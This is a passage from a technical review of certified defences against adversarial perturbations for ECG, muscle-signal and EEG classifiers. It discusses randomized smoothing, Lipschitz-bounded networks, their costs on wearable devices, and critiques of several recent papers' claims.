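| About 320 million | 2.74 | 10 µV |

The alternative is to add more noise. With 1,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to rise from 0.5 to about 1.11 to cover a change of 10 microvolts in every sample. The noise's standard deviation would then be 0.22 millivolts, slightly more than the ECG's own. Even at σ = 0.5, the noise is 0.1 millivolts per sample, comparable with the P wave, the small bump before each main spike. Cardiologists look for a missing P wave when they diagnose atrial fibrillation. A network may still find the P wave by averaging over neighbouring samples and successive beats, but only a test on real ECGs can show how much accuracy it loses.

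The fixed template that Zhang and colleagues used against the P300 speller has a norm of 4, so a certificate that covers it requires even more noise. With 1,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to exceed 1.62.

A higher sampling rate increases the norm of the same disturbance, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the guarantee. Doubling the rate replaces each noisy sample with two, and a classifier that averages each pair can tolerate 1.4 times as much noise. The radius can then grow as fast as the norm, which keeps the guarantee at 4.5 microvolts. Cohen and colleagues make this argument for the resolution of photographs. It applies less well to longer recordings, because ten more seconds give the classifier more evidence about a steady rhythm but none about a single abnormal beat.

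The figures in microvolts also assume a fixed divisor of 0.2 millivolts. If the program recomputes the divisor for each recording before adding noise, the radius holds only for the normalised values.

### One network with five masks

The easiest way to enlarge the certified radius without adding more noise is to bring the votes closer to unanimous. Averaging several separately trained networks does this but multiplies the training time. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar effect from a single network in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*.

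During training, they added noise to each recording and then applied a random mask that set about 10% of its time points to zero, so that the network learned to handle gaps. Some masks removed scattered points and others continuous stretches. For certification, they drew five such masks and kept them fixed. The program applied each mask separately to every noisy copy, averaged the network's five sets of scores, and counted the class with the highest average as one vote.

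Averaging helps because it reduces how much the margin varies between noisy copies, so the margin is less likely to fall below zero and produce a wrong vote. If the outputs under different masks have a correlation ζ, averaging m of them multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m, which is 0.6 for ζ = 0.5 and five masks. A class whose average margin is one standard deviation above zero without masks would then win about 90% of the votes instead of 84%. This assumes, as the proof does, that masking leaves the average margin unchanged, which is reasonable only if the masks remove little information.

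Dong and colleagues fixed the masks because they used an earlier certificate, by Bai Li and colleagues, that requires the base classifier to always give the same output for the same input. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows a random base classifier, so it would still hold with fresh masks, and it would usually give a somewhat larger radius.

The six datasets came from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. One has chlorine sensor readings, two are simulated, and three record motion. The recordings have only 60 to 300 samples. The same radius spread over a 3,000-sample ECG would allow between a third and a seventh as much change per sample. Dong and colleagues tested three networks on each dataset: InceptionTime, which uses convolutions; LSTM-FCN, which uses convolutions and also processes the samples in sequence; and MACNN, which uses attention to weight parts of the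 signal.

The masks helped most on the chlorine data, where ordinary smoothing had done poorly. These are the average certified radii and accuracies for InceptionTime with σ = 0.4:

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, scattered masks | One network, continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor | 0.243; 59.5% | 0.361; 61.7% | 0.532; 58.5% | 0.540; 60.4% |
| Motion (CricketX) | 0.814; 83.1% | 0.862; 84.6% | 0.862; 84.4% | 0.874; 81.5% |
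| Simulated (SyntheticControl) | 0.902; 99.7% | 0.912; 99.7% | 0.808; 84.0% | 0.776; 91.0% |

The masks reduced both the radius and the accuracy on the simulated control charts. They also generally lowered the accuracy of LSTM-FCN, for example from 72.6% to 67–69% on CricketX. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to sequential networks being sensitive to missing values.

The average radii should be treated with some caution. With σ = 1.6, InceptionTime with continuous masks has an average radius of 3.75 on the chlorine data but only 54.5% accuracy on this three-class task. If every correct answer had the largest radius that 1,000 votes can certify and every wrong answer counted as zero, the average would be at most 2.15. The published average must therefore either leave out the wrong answers or include their radii. Either way, it can rise as the classifier becomes less useful. Certified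 accuracy doesn't have this flaw, and Dong and colleagues' certified accuracy plots for the chlorine data also favour the masks.

They also attacked the smoothed classifiers directly. On the chlorine data, perturbations with a norm of 0.25 fooled an undefended network 98% of the time, an ordinary smoothed one 55%, and the masked versions 24–26%. At a norm of 1, the masked versions were fooled 84–87% of the time. On CricketX, the masks made little difference at small norms, and at a norm of 1 the continuous masks were fooled 39% of the time, compared with 32% for ordinary smoothing.

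Training took about as long as for one network, a fifth of the time for five. The method saves no time after training, since five masks and 1,000 noisy copies require 5,000 runs of the network for every recording. Running time matters more than training time for a device whose network is trained once and then used for years.

### Smoothing a forecast

A forecaster predicts a probability distribution over future values rather than a class that can be chosen by vote, so a certificate has to limit how far that whole distribution can move.

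In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) measured the forecast's movement by the Wasserstein distance. For predictions of a single number, this is the average gap between matching percentiles of the two forecasts. Their smoothed forecaster repeatedly adds noise to the past values and draws one possible future from the original forecaster. The collected futures form the new forecast.

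Their theorem bounds the movement per unit of ℓ2 change in the input, for very small changes:

movement / ‖δ‖₂ ≤ (1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast assigns to values no greater than r, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If the forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the bound is s/σ. For a demand forecast with s = 20 units and σ = 0.5, an input change of norm 0.01 can move the forecast by at most about 0.4 units. A corollary extends the guarantee to changes of any size if extreme forecasts are rare enough, but its bound includes a constant with no explicit value.

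Yoon and colleagues tested DeepAR, a widely used forecasting network, on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and a set of daily series. Smoothing usually improved the forecasts under moderate and strong attacks but sometimes made them slightly worse under weak ones. Training on noisy data, which gives no certificate by itself, usually helped more than smoothing. Smoothing the noise-trained network sometimes improved its forecasts further under strong attacks.

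They also point out that a program can add the noise to another representation of the signal, such as its frequencies, and obtain an ℓ2 guarantee there. This could suit signals better than a guarantee based on the distance between raw samples. The program would have to weight some frequencies more heavily than others, though, because the standard transform preserves the ℓ2 norm and would leave the guarantee unchanged.

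Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, considered an attacker who changes the forecast for one series by altering others, such as the prices of other stocks. Their certificate bounds the change in any cumulative probability of the forecast by √k · ‖δ‖₂/σ, where k is the number of series. They stress that the bound holds for perturbations of any size, but it is uninformative once ‖δ‖₂ reaches σ/√k, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. With ten series and σ = 0.5, that happens at a norm of 0.16.

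In the experiments, smoothing gave little protection against wide attacks. On the traffic data, the undefended network's error score was 0.228 without an attack and 0.464 under the widest deterministic attack. Under that attack, the smoothed network scored 0.424, a network trained on noise but not smoothed scored 0.406, and a network trained against simulated attacks, without any certificate, scored 0.197. On the electricity data, the smoothed network did no better than the undefended one under the same kind of attack.

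### CPR measures accuracy, not a radius

The ECG study *CPR*, from December 2025, claims to match "the certified robustness of Randomized Smoothing" with a single run of the network. If true, this would remove the main practical objection to smoothing. However, Jia and Liao show only that the two methods have matching scores under one type of attack. They report no certified radius or certified accuracy for either method.

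CPR splits each ECG into two internal descriptions, one of the heartbeat's shape and one of the background. During training, a mask marks the heartbeat parts of the trace. The network learns to rebuild those parts from the shape description and everything else from the background description. It also learns to keep the shape description unchanged when the background changes or when a simple attack alters the input.

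Jia and Liao tested it on PTB-XL, a large public ECG archive, against smooth perturbations like those of Han and colleagues. They measured the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1:

| Method | F1, original ECGs | F1, smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
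| Training on the same attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

In a direct test on ECGs, smoothing recovered a little over a third of the score lost to the attack and slightly improved the score on original recordings. CPR performed about as well against this attack, but nothing limits how far a stronger or different attack could lower its score. For the smoothed classifier, a certificate could set such a limit for perturbations within its radius. The network trained on the smooth attack scored higher than both methods in this test, but it has no certificate.

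A proof in an appendix to *CPR* is meant to show that the encoder, the part of the network that produces the heartbeat description, ignores every change outside the marked heartbeats. Even if the proof were correct, it would not cover changes to the heartbeats themselves, where an attacker can imitate disease. It also replaces the encoder with a linear approximation and assumes that training has found the best possible solution.

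Its central step doesn't hold even then. Jia and Liao reason that training penalises only errors in the rebuilt heartbeats, so using the background doesn't reduce those errors, and a penalty on large weights shrinks the background weights to zero. But background samples can help to rebuild a heartbeat. The flat stretch just before a beat, for example, shows how far the baseline has drifted. Using those samples would then reduce the errors, so their weights would not shrink to zero.

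CPR is therefore an empirical defence. Its speed advantage is plausible, since one run takes less computation than hundreds, but Jia and Liao give no timings for either method.

### Delay and battery life

For a continuous monitor, the number of votes determines both the delay and the energy use. Suppose that a wearable device analyses a new ten-second window every ten seconds, and that one run of its network takes a millisecond and a millijoule. These are round figures for illustration:

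| Runs per window | Computing time per window | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 s | 9 J |
| 100 | 0.1 s | 860 J |
| 1,000 | 1 s | 8,600 J |
| 100,000 | 100 s | 860,000 J |

A 300-milliampere-hour watch battery holds about 4,000 joules. A hundred votes per window would use about a fifth of that energy every day, and a thousand would use about twice the battery's capacity. With 100,000 votes, the device would fall further behind with each window. Parallel processors can shorten the delay, but they don't reduce the number of calculations. A hospital server that analyses stored ECGs can run many more votes per window than a watch or an implant.

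The manufacturer could measure certified accuracy once, on a test set, and the device could then run the faster voting procedure instead of computing a radius for every window. In Cohen and colleagues' image tests, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while classifying it with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds. But no one would then know whether a particular recording had a large radius.

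Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by only about 20% at the same confidence. The loss is larger for the most robust inputs. In the ECG example, where every vote agrees, going from 100,000 votes to 1,000 reduces the radius by 35%. The loss grows with further cuts, and *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) reports that with only 100 samples, certified accuracy falls quickly to zero as the radius grows.

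Another approach is to stop collecting votes as soon as the answer is clear. Voráček considers a program that only has to decide whether an input is certifiable at a chosen radius, such as one that corresponds to a known amplifier error. For each possible value of p_A, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 units. The program can therefore reject a value once its gambler reaches 1,000 units, and the chance of rejecting a correct value is at most 0.001 even if the program checks after every vote.

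On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this took an average of 531 samples at a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method, and the time per image fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. At a radius of 2, it took an average of 2,130 samples, compared with 4,623. The same principle would help with modest goals for signals. In the ECG example, about 50 unanimous votes are enough to certify against a change of 2 microvolts at every sample of the recording.

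Adaptive stopping takes longest when the vote share is close to the threshold, so an attacker who pushes recordings toward the threshold could drain a device's battery without changing any diagnosis. Capping the number of samples would limit the drain but lead to more abstentions.

Voráček also randomizes the confidence bound itself to remove unnecessary conservatism. For the unanimous ECG, a typical draw would raise the radius from 1.23 to about 1.25.

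All of these methods still run the network many times on each new input. *RRISE* (2026) describes this as a barrier where quick answers matter, and proposes a surrogate that estimates the radius instead. Its estimate is a certificate only if there is a proven limit on how much it can overestimate the radius.

In *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of samples to roughly its square root, so a thousand steps could replace a million. Their method needs a quantum computer and first converts the time series into a list of the patterns, or "words", that occur in it. The noise flips bits in that list, so the certificate covers changes up to a certain number of flipped bits, not up to a certain change in voltage. A voltage change can alter several words even if it is small, or none even if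 it is large.

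## Networks with bounded sensitivity for muscle, heart and brain signals, 2020–2026

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can certify its answer in a single run, whereas randomized smoothing needs hundreds or thousands of runs. It is difficult to make the constant small enough to be useful. Researchers in Bucharest and Paris did this for a small gesture classifier, but their bound applies to changes in calculated features, not in the muscle voltage itself. A 2024 ECG network has a bound only on its last stage, which is not enough for a certificate. An EEG audit from July 2026 reports that certificates held while accuracy collapsed, but the check that held did not guarantee the predicted class.

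### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network F gives each class a score, and the program picks the class with the highest one. F has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L if, for every input x and every perturbation δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

A perturbation of norm ε can therefore move the list of scores by at most L·ε. To change the answer, an attacker has to close the margin M between the highest score and the next one. The shortest way is to lower the highest score by M/2 and raise the other by M/2, which moves the list by √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. If L·ε is smaller than that, the attack cannot succeed. The class is therefore safe as long as

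M > √2 · L · ε

and the certified radius is M/(√2·L). With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2/14.1, or about 0.14. For ℓ∞ certificates the factor is 2 instead of √2, because every score can move by the full L·ε.

On the ten-second ECG from the smoothing example, a radius of 0.14 covers a change of about half a microvolt at every sample, whereas smoothing with a thousand unanimous votes covers 4.5 microvolts. A network with L = 10 would need a margin of about 39 to cover 10 microvolts.

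Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten but leaves the certified radius unchanged, so neither number means much alone. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, describes an ordinary image network that had a margin of 10.2 on one photograph. A perturbation of norm 0.07 erased that margin. On the same photograph, a network with a small known constant had a certified radius of 0.24.

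### Why multiplying the layers gives a loose bound

A standard network alternates weight matrices with a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A matrix W can stretch an input by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, and ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of all the layers' spectral norms is a valid L. Finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026), so most methods compute an upper bound on it.

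The product of the layers' spectral norms is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the two match only when each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the opposite. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. Together the layers leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius computed from the product would be a hundredth of the radius computed from the true constant.

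Multiplying the matrices before taking the norm would give the right answer here, but in general it can underestimate the network's sensitivity. Suppose two units copy the same input and the next layer subtracts one from the other. While both units are on, any change in the input cancels, and the multiplied matrices give a constant of zero. If ReLU switches one unit off, the other's change passes through in full.

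Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, proved that this problem disappears if no weight is negative. Nothing can cancel in such a network, so switching a unit off only reduces what gets through. The worst case is the one with every unit on, and for three layers the constant is simply

L = ‖W₃ · W₂ · W₁‖

The bound for networks with both positive and negative weights considers every combination of units switched on and off. In 1,000 random networks with three small layers, it averaged 45% of the product of the layers' norms. Those networks had 16 hidden units, which makes 65,536 combinations. Checking every combination would be infeasible in a network with hundreds of hidden units.

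Non-negative weights limit what a network can learn. Raising an input can never lower any class's score, so it can favor one gesture over another only by raising that gesture's score more.

### Gestures from muscle signals

In a master's thesis, Neacșu (2019) measured how much accuracy a gesture classifier loses when training limits its Lipschitz constant. The program divided recordings from the eight-electrode Myo armband into windows of 250 milliseconds and calculated eight features per electrode, such as the mean absolute value and the number of times the signal crossed zero. A network with six hidden layers used the resulting 64 numbers to identify which of seven gestures the person made. Calculating the features and classifying the gesture took 4.4 milliseconds in total.

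Without any limit on the spectral norms of its layers, the network reached 99.78% accuracy, but its estimated Lipschitz constant was 1.59 billion. Even a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of only about four billionths. When Neacșu kept the spectral norm of every layer below 1, accuracy fell to 71.43%. Allowing each layer a norm of up to 7 raised accuracy to 93.04%, but the bound on the Lipschitz constant rose to about 48,000 because it is the product of the norms of seven weight matrices.

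The better approach was to limit all the layers jointly. Training keeps every weight non-negative and also requires

‖W₇ · … · W₁‖ ≤ ϑ

where ϑ is the largest Lipschitz constant the designer will accept. One layer can then stretch its input a lot if the others make up for it. After each training step, the program takes one layer at a time, holds the others fixed, and replaces that layer's weights with the closest ones that satisfy both conditions. This replacement, called a projection, is slow. In the 2019 version, a single matrix of 128 by 128 weights needed up to about 10,000 iterations.

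Neacșu developed the method with Jean-Christophe Pesquet and Corneliu Burileanu, beginning with the 2020 conference paper *Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off For Positively Weighted Neural Networks*. A preprint of their journal article covered two datasets. The published version, Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu (2024), in *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks*, covers four. Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis, gives the Lipschitz constant needed for each level of accuracy:

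| Dataset | Accuracy | L with a separate limit on each layer | L with a joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 gestures | 75% | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 7 gestures | 85% | 74 | 0.65 |
| 7 gestures | 95% | 139,000 | 0.95 |
| 13 gestures | 95% | 231 million | 1.25 |
| 24 gestures | 85% | 463 million | 1.96 |
| 53 gestures | 85% | 2.9 billion | 3.88 |

With the joint limit, raising accuracy on seven gestures from 75% to 95% less than tripled the Lipschitz constant. At 95% accuracy, the constant was 0.95 with the exact projection and 5.68 with a faster approximation.

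The model that Neacșu chose as the best compromise has an accuracy of 92.95% and a constant of 0.87. It misclassifies about one gesture in 14, compared with one in 450 for the unconstrained network, a difference that would be obvious to someone using a prosthetic hand all day. These figures are hard to reconcile with Neacșu's conclusion that robustness is possible "without sacrificing accuracy".

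A constant of 0.87 gives a certified radius of 0.81 times the margin. The thesis summary reports neither margins nor certified accuracy, so it does not show how many gestures have a useful certificate.

Neacșu also attacked the chosen model with five standard methods. One comparison network had no constraint and 92.99% accuracy. It is a sensible control because accuracy on clean data can't explain a difference between it and the chosen model. Other tests added noise to the raw signal to imitate hair or sweat under the electrodes, and used live recordings from ten volunteers. Neacșu reports that the constrained networks were more reliable than conventional ones.

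The certificate applies to changes in the 64 features. Extending it to the voltage would require a bound on how much each feature can change when the voltage does. The mean absolute value is easy to bound because it can't change by more than the largest change to any sample. The count of zero crossings, however, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change in voltage can make it jump. When the muscle is at rest and the signal hovers around zero, a change of a fraction of a microvolt can push a sample across zero and raise the count by two. The certificate therefore protects against an attacker who edits the features, but not against a radio attacker like Xie's, who alters the voltage.

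### An ECG network with one bounded stage

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) presents CASLCNet, a classifier with a similar gap, but in the middle of the network. CASLCNet first extracts 512 features with a convolutional network, then classifies them with a stage whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Each unit in that last stage stores a list of reference values w and outputs ‖u − w‖∞ + b, the largest absolute difference between w and its input u, plus a constant b. If no number in the input changes by more than t, the output can't change by more than t either. The same holds for any stack of such units, so half the margin is a certified ℓ∞ radius for the 512 features.

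But an attacker alters the ECG, and nothing limits how much the convolutional part amplifies the change. If it amplifies the change a thousandfold, the certified radius at the ECG is a thousandth of the radius at the features.

Channel suppression, the other half of the design, makes certification even harder. A small auxiliary classifier predicts the diagnosis partway through the network, which then strengthens the internal channels that usually matter for that diagnosis and weakens the rest. If a tiny perturbation changes the prediction, all these channel weights switch at once. Because the output can then jump, the network generally has no finite Lipschitz constant.

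Chen, Si and colleagues tested robustness only with attacks and reported no certified radius or certified accuracy. They used single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH archive, in five classes, and longer recordings from the CPSC2018 competition, in nine classes. They also trained the network on adversarial examples. On the heartbeats, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy from 92% to 85% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, to 53% at 0.2 and to 23% at 0.3.

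Their headline robustness score for this test is 91.03%, which they define as clean accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy over the range of attack sizes. Neither factor can be above 92.44%, so the score can't exceed about 85%, and the accuracies they list give about 61%. They may have normalised the average in a way they don't describe. The accuracies at each attack size are a better guide to robustness.

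The CPSC2018 results show why attack tests can't replace a certificate. Projected gradient descent with 100 steps and a limit of 0.01 left accuracy unchanged at 84.9%. At a limit of 0.1, accuracy was still 74.7%. But a different attack, which carries momentum from one step to the next, cut accuracy to 61.3% at the 0.01 limit. The perturbations it found are also allowed at the larger limit, so worst-case accuracy is at most 61.3% at both limits. Projected gradient descent missed perturbations that lower accuracy, and a stronger attack might find more.

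### The EEG audit of July 2026

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, argues that a certificate can pass while an EEG classifier stops working. The data came from nine people imagining four different movements. Bindra trained EEGNet on each person's first session and tested it on a second, where accuracy averaged 59.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. When Bindra shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to 22%, so the network had learned something real from the EEG.

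Bindra's audit had three parts. Bindra first multiplied bounds on the layers to get L and checked whether perturbations of norm ε moved the scores by at most L·ε. Bindra then counted the correctly classified recordings with a margin above √2·L·ε, and finally used projected gradient descent, with 40 steps and two restarts, to try to change the answers.

| ε | Scores moved by at most L·ε | Certified by margin | Accuracy under attack |
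|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 59.4% |
| 0.05 | Yes, all nine people | 0% | 53.7% |
| 0.10 | Yes, all nine people | 0% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | Yes, all nine people | 0% | 33.7% |
| 0.50 | Yes, all nine people | 0% | 17.2% |
| 1.00 | Yes, all nine people | 0% | 3.0% |

At ε = 0.25 the network lost 25.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 29.6). In the abstract, Bindra reports this loss alongside a "Lipschitz-style certificate" that remained valid for all nine people.

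That certificate checks only how far the scores move, not whether the class stays the same. If L is a valid bound, the check must hold for every perturbation, including those that change the class. Suppose L is 1,000 and the margin is 2. At ε = 0.25 the scores may move by up to 250, but a movement of 1.5 is enough to change the class, so an attack can succeed while the check still holds.

The margin test is the real certificate, and it did not fail in the sense of the title, because no attack changed the answer for a recording that the test had certified. But the test certified nothing in the audit at any ε above zero. With L = 1,000, it would require a margin of 354 at ε = 0.25, which the network doesn't have. The result shows that a bound obtained by multiplying the layers' individual bounds was too loose to be useful for this network, and that a limit on how far the scores can move doesn't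 by itself guarantee that the answer stays the same.

Bindra acknowledges most of this in the body of the paper, calling the finding "a gap, not a contradiction" and attributing it partly to the loose bound. The abstract makes a much stronger claim and adds that the gap persists across two older EEG methods, which pick out informative patterns across the electrodes and classify them with a simple statistical rule. Both are vulnerable, losing 33.5 and 24.4 points at ε = 0.25, but Bindra didn't compute a Lipschitz bound for them, so there was no certificate for the attack to contradict.

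However tight the bound, at most 33.7% of these recordings could be certified as correct at ε = 0.25, and 53.7% at ε = 0.05, because the network misclassifies the rest under attack. Certifying more would require a different network. Bindra doesn't explicitly state which norm limits the attack. The random perturbations in the same audit use ℓ2, and the comparison in the table assumes the attack does too.

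### Sensor noise and lost channels

Bindra also tested EEGNet on faults that can occur without an attacker. The program added these faults after standardising each recording, so they simulate errors in the network's input rather than at the electrode.

| Fault | Severity | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise at every sample | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| Random noise at every sample | 0.25 | 16.2 |
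| Random noise at every sample | 0.50 | 30.9 |
| Noise in the high-beta band (fast brain rhythms) | 0.25 | 25.5 |
| Lost channels | 0.10 | 15.6 |
| Lost channels | 0.25 | 24.5 |
| Lost channels | 0.50 | 28.7 |
| Amplitude scaled | 0.50 | 29.6 |
| Shift in time | 32 | 1.7 |

The network does about as badly with a quarter of the channels missing as it does under the attack at ε = 0.25. A person who depends on the device is much more likely to have a few loose electrodes than to face an attacker.

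These faults are very large in the ℓ2 norm. If a channel has 1,000 samples with a standard deviation of 1, replacing it with zeros is a change of norm √1,000, or about 32. A certified radius of 0.25 is far too small to cover this. For loose electrodes, a proof that no change to a single channel, however large, can alter the prediction would be more useful.

The time shift is also large by either norm, but it hardly affected accuracy. It changed 12% of individual predictions, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right.

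### What a better-designed network would need

Bindra applied a bound to a network after ordinary training. According to Brau and colleagues, that seldom produces useful certificates, because nothing in ordinary training keeps L small or pushes the inputs away from the boundary between classes. Designers now usually build the network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. There are three main ways to do it:

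- Add a penalty to the training loss for weight matrices that are far from preserving lengths. This is simple, but the weights usually end up only close to the target, so there is no strict guarantee.
- Calculate each weight matrix from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always gives a spectral norm of at most 1. With most of these formulas, the program can do the calculation once after training and store the result.
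- Start with matrices that preserve lengths, and let the training algorithm move only to other matrices that do. Researchers have not yet found a way to do this directly for ordinary convolutional filters.

Training also has to reward a large margin M. One common loss is max(0, √2·L·ε − M), which reaches zero once a training example has enough margin for a certificate at the chosen ε. With L = 1, certifying at ε = 0.25 takes a margin of only about 0.35. However, large margins are harder to achieve in such a network, and *LiST* argues that fixing L at 1 often prevents them.

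An EEG network built and trained in this way would be a much fairer test of Lipschitz certificates than the July audit. Bindra instead suggests keeping the ordinary network and computing a tighter local bound that only has to hold near real recordings. *LEL* (2025) uses Lipschitz constraints to make emotion recognition more stable, and describes earlier EEG work with such constraints as preliminary.

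A shortage of data may be an obstacle. In one study that Brau and colleagues cite, doubling a training set of small photographs added about 5% to certified accuracy. Photographs are easy to collect or generate, but Bindra's EEG dataset covers nine people.

Standard attention layers, which let a network weight distant parts of a signal according to their content, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built from these layers, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Designers who want certificates for long ECG or EEG recordings therefore currently have good reason to choose convolutional networks.

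Even a correct theorem can produce false certificates if the program computes L wrongly. The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and every radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe an exploit of errors in one published certifier, which certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as safe at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Bindra's check on score movement would help here, because L is too small if the scores ever move by more than L·ε.

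With a sound certificate of this type, a battery-powered monitor would run the network once, subtract the second-highest score from the highest, and divide the difference by a number the manufacturer computed in advance. This would take about a thousandth of the energy of smoothing with a thousand votes.

The proof also works with distances other than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Brau and colleagues point to a text classifier with a certified radius measured in edits, such as inserting or deleting a character. The certificate relies on a bound on how much one edit can change each layer's output. The same approach could work for signals with a distance that treats a short delay as a small change, if someone can bound how much such a delay changes each layer's output.

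## Certified defences for images and speech compared with those for signals

Certified defences have advanced further for photographs than for sound or physiological signals. In 2019, the original smoothing study certified 49% of its ImageNet test photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A 2025 study reached 74% using large pretrained networks. Speech researchers have adapted smoothing to transcription and speaker recognition, but their proofs cover only part of the defences they tested. A 2026 audio study points out that a radius means little unless the reader knows where in the processing the noise was added, and this applies to ECG certificates too.

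### How the image results improved

An ImageNet photograph belongs to one of 1,000 classes and, at the usual size, contains 150,528 numbers. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of about a third of one 8-bit brightness step in every number.

Ordinary classifiers handle noisy photographs badly, so denoised smoothing puts a denoising network in front of the classifier. The 2019 theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

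Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, took their denoiser from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by predicting the noise in noisy photographs. The certification program tells the model how strong the noise is, gets a prediction in one step and subtracts it. If the true noise is σε and the prediction is σε̂, the classifier receives

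x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The leftover error tends to grow with σ, and a classifier trained on clean photographs has never seen errors of this kind. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore searched for noise that still confused the classifier after denoising, and trained the classifier on the results. These are the percentages of photographs they certified:

| ℓ2 radius | Networks used unchanged | Classifier trained on denoised photographs | Classifier trained on the most confusing noise |
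|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 2 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

They tested only 100 photographs, so the 95% confidence interval for the 74% runs from about 64% to 82%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) finds that removing the noise in several steps instead of one adds random variation and lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

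*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for ℓ2 certificates. Lipschitz certificates have no sampling error, but they cover far fewer ImageNet photographs than smoothing certificates do. The two-billion-parameter network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network in the same paper. A version of the LipNeXt network trained for smaller radii certifies 41.2% at a radius of 0.14.

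Hu and colleagues avoid convolutional filters, which are hard to keep length-preserving during training. They prove that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and, if the weight is −1, flip its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its internal channels one position, and uses length-preserving matrices for the rest of its computation.

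Hu and colleagues also give a version of the shift for sequences, which could suit an ECG. Their network adds a code that marks each position. Without that code, a stack of these layers followed by their pooling step gives exactly the same output if the recording rotates in time, with samples that leave one end re-entering at the other. A real delay differs from a rotation only at the ends of the recording. Leaving out the code lowered certified accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.1%, so making the network tolerate delays may reduce certified accuracy only slightly, but they tested it only on photographs.

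### Denoisers and data for signals

When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network, its ordinary accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy fell, because the training set was too small. Adding generated images to the training set solved this. For one network, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 from 73.2% to 79.2%.

Training on generated data has limits. Brau and colleagues cite an empirical defence for CIFAR-10 that was trained on 300 million generated pictures and classified 74% of pictures correctly under attack. Its designers estimated that approaching the apparent ceiling of 90% would take about a billion times as much computation.

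Studies of attacks and certificates for signals have used much less data. The 2017 competition set has 8,528 ECGs, and the EEG audit used data from nine people. Hospitals store far more ECGs, and a denoiser can learn from recordings that have no diagnosis attached. One ECG generator produces traces that most cardiologists in a small test could not tell from real ones. The data and models needed for denoised smoothing of ECGs therefore seem obtainable.

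However, a medical denoiser could introduce a new kind of error by adding features that the original recording lacks. A one-step diffusion denoiser approximates the average of the clean recordings that could have produced the noisy one. If noise hides the part of an ECG where a P wave would be, and most training ECGs have a P wave there, the denoiser will tend to add one. An ECG with atrial fibrillation, which lacks P waves, could then look normal in nearly every noisy copy, and the program would certify a wrong diagnosis with a large radius. Researchers could detect this by reporting certified accuracy separately for each disease.

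### Voting on a sentence

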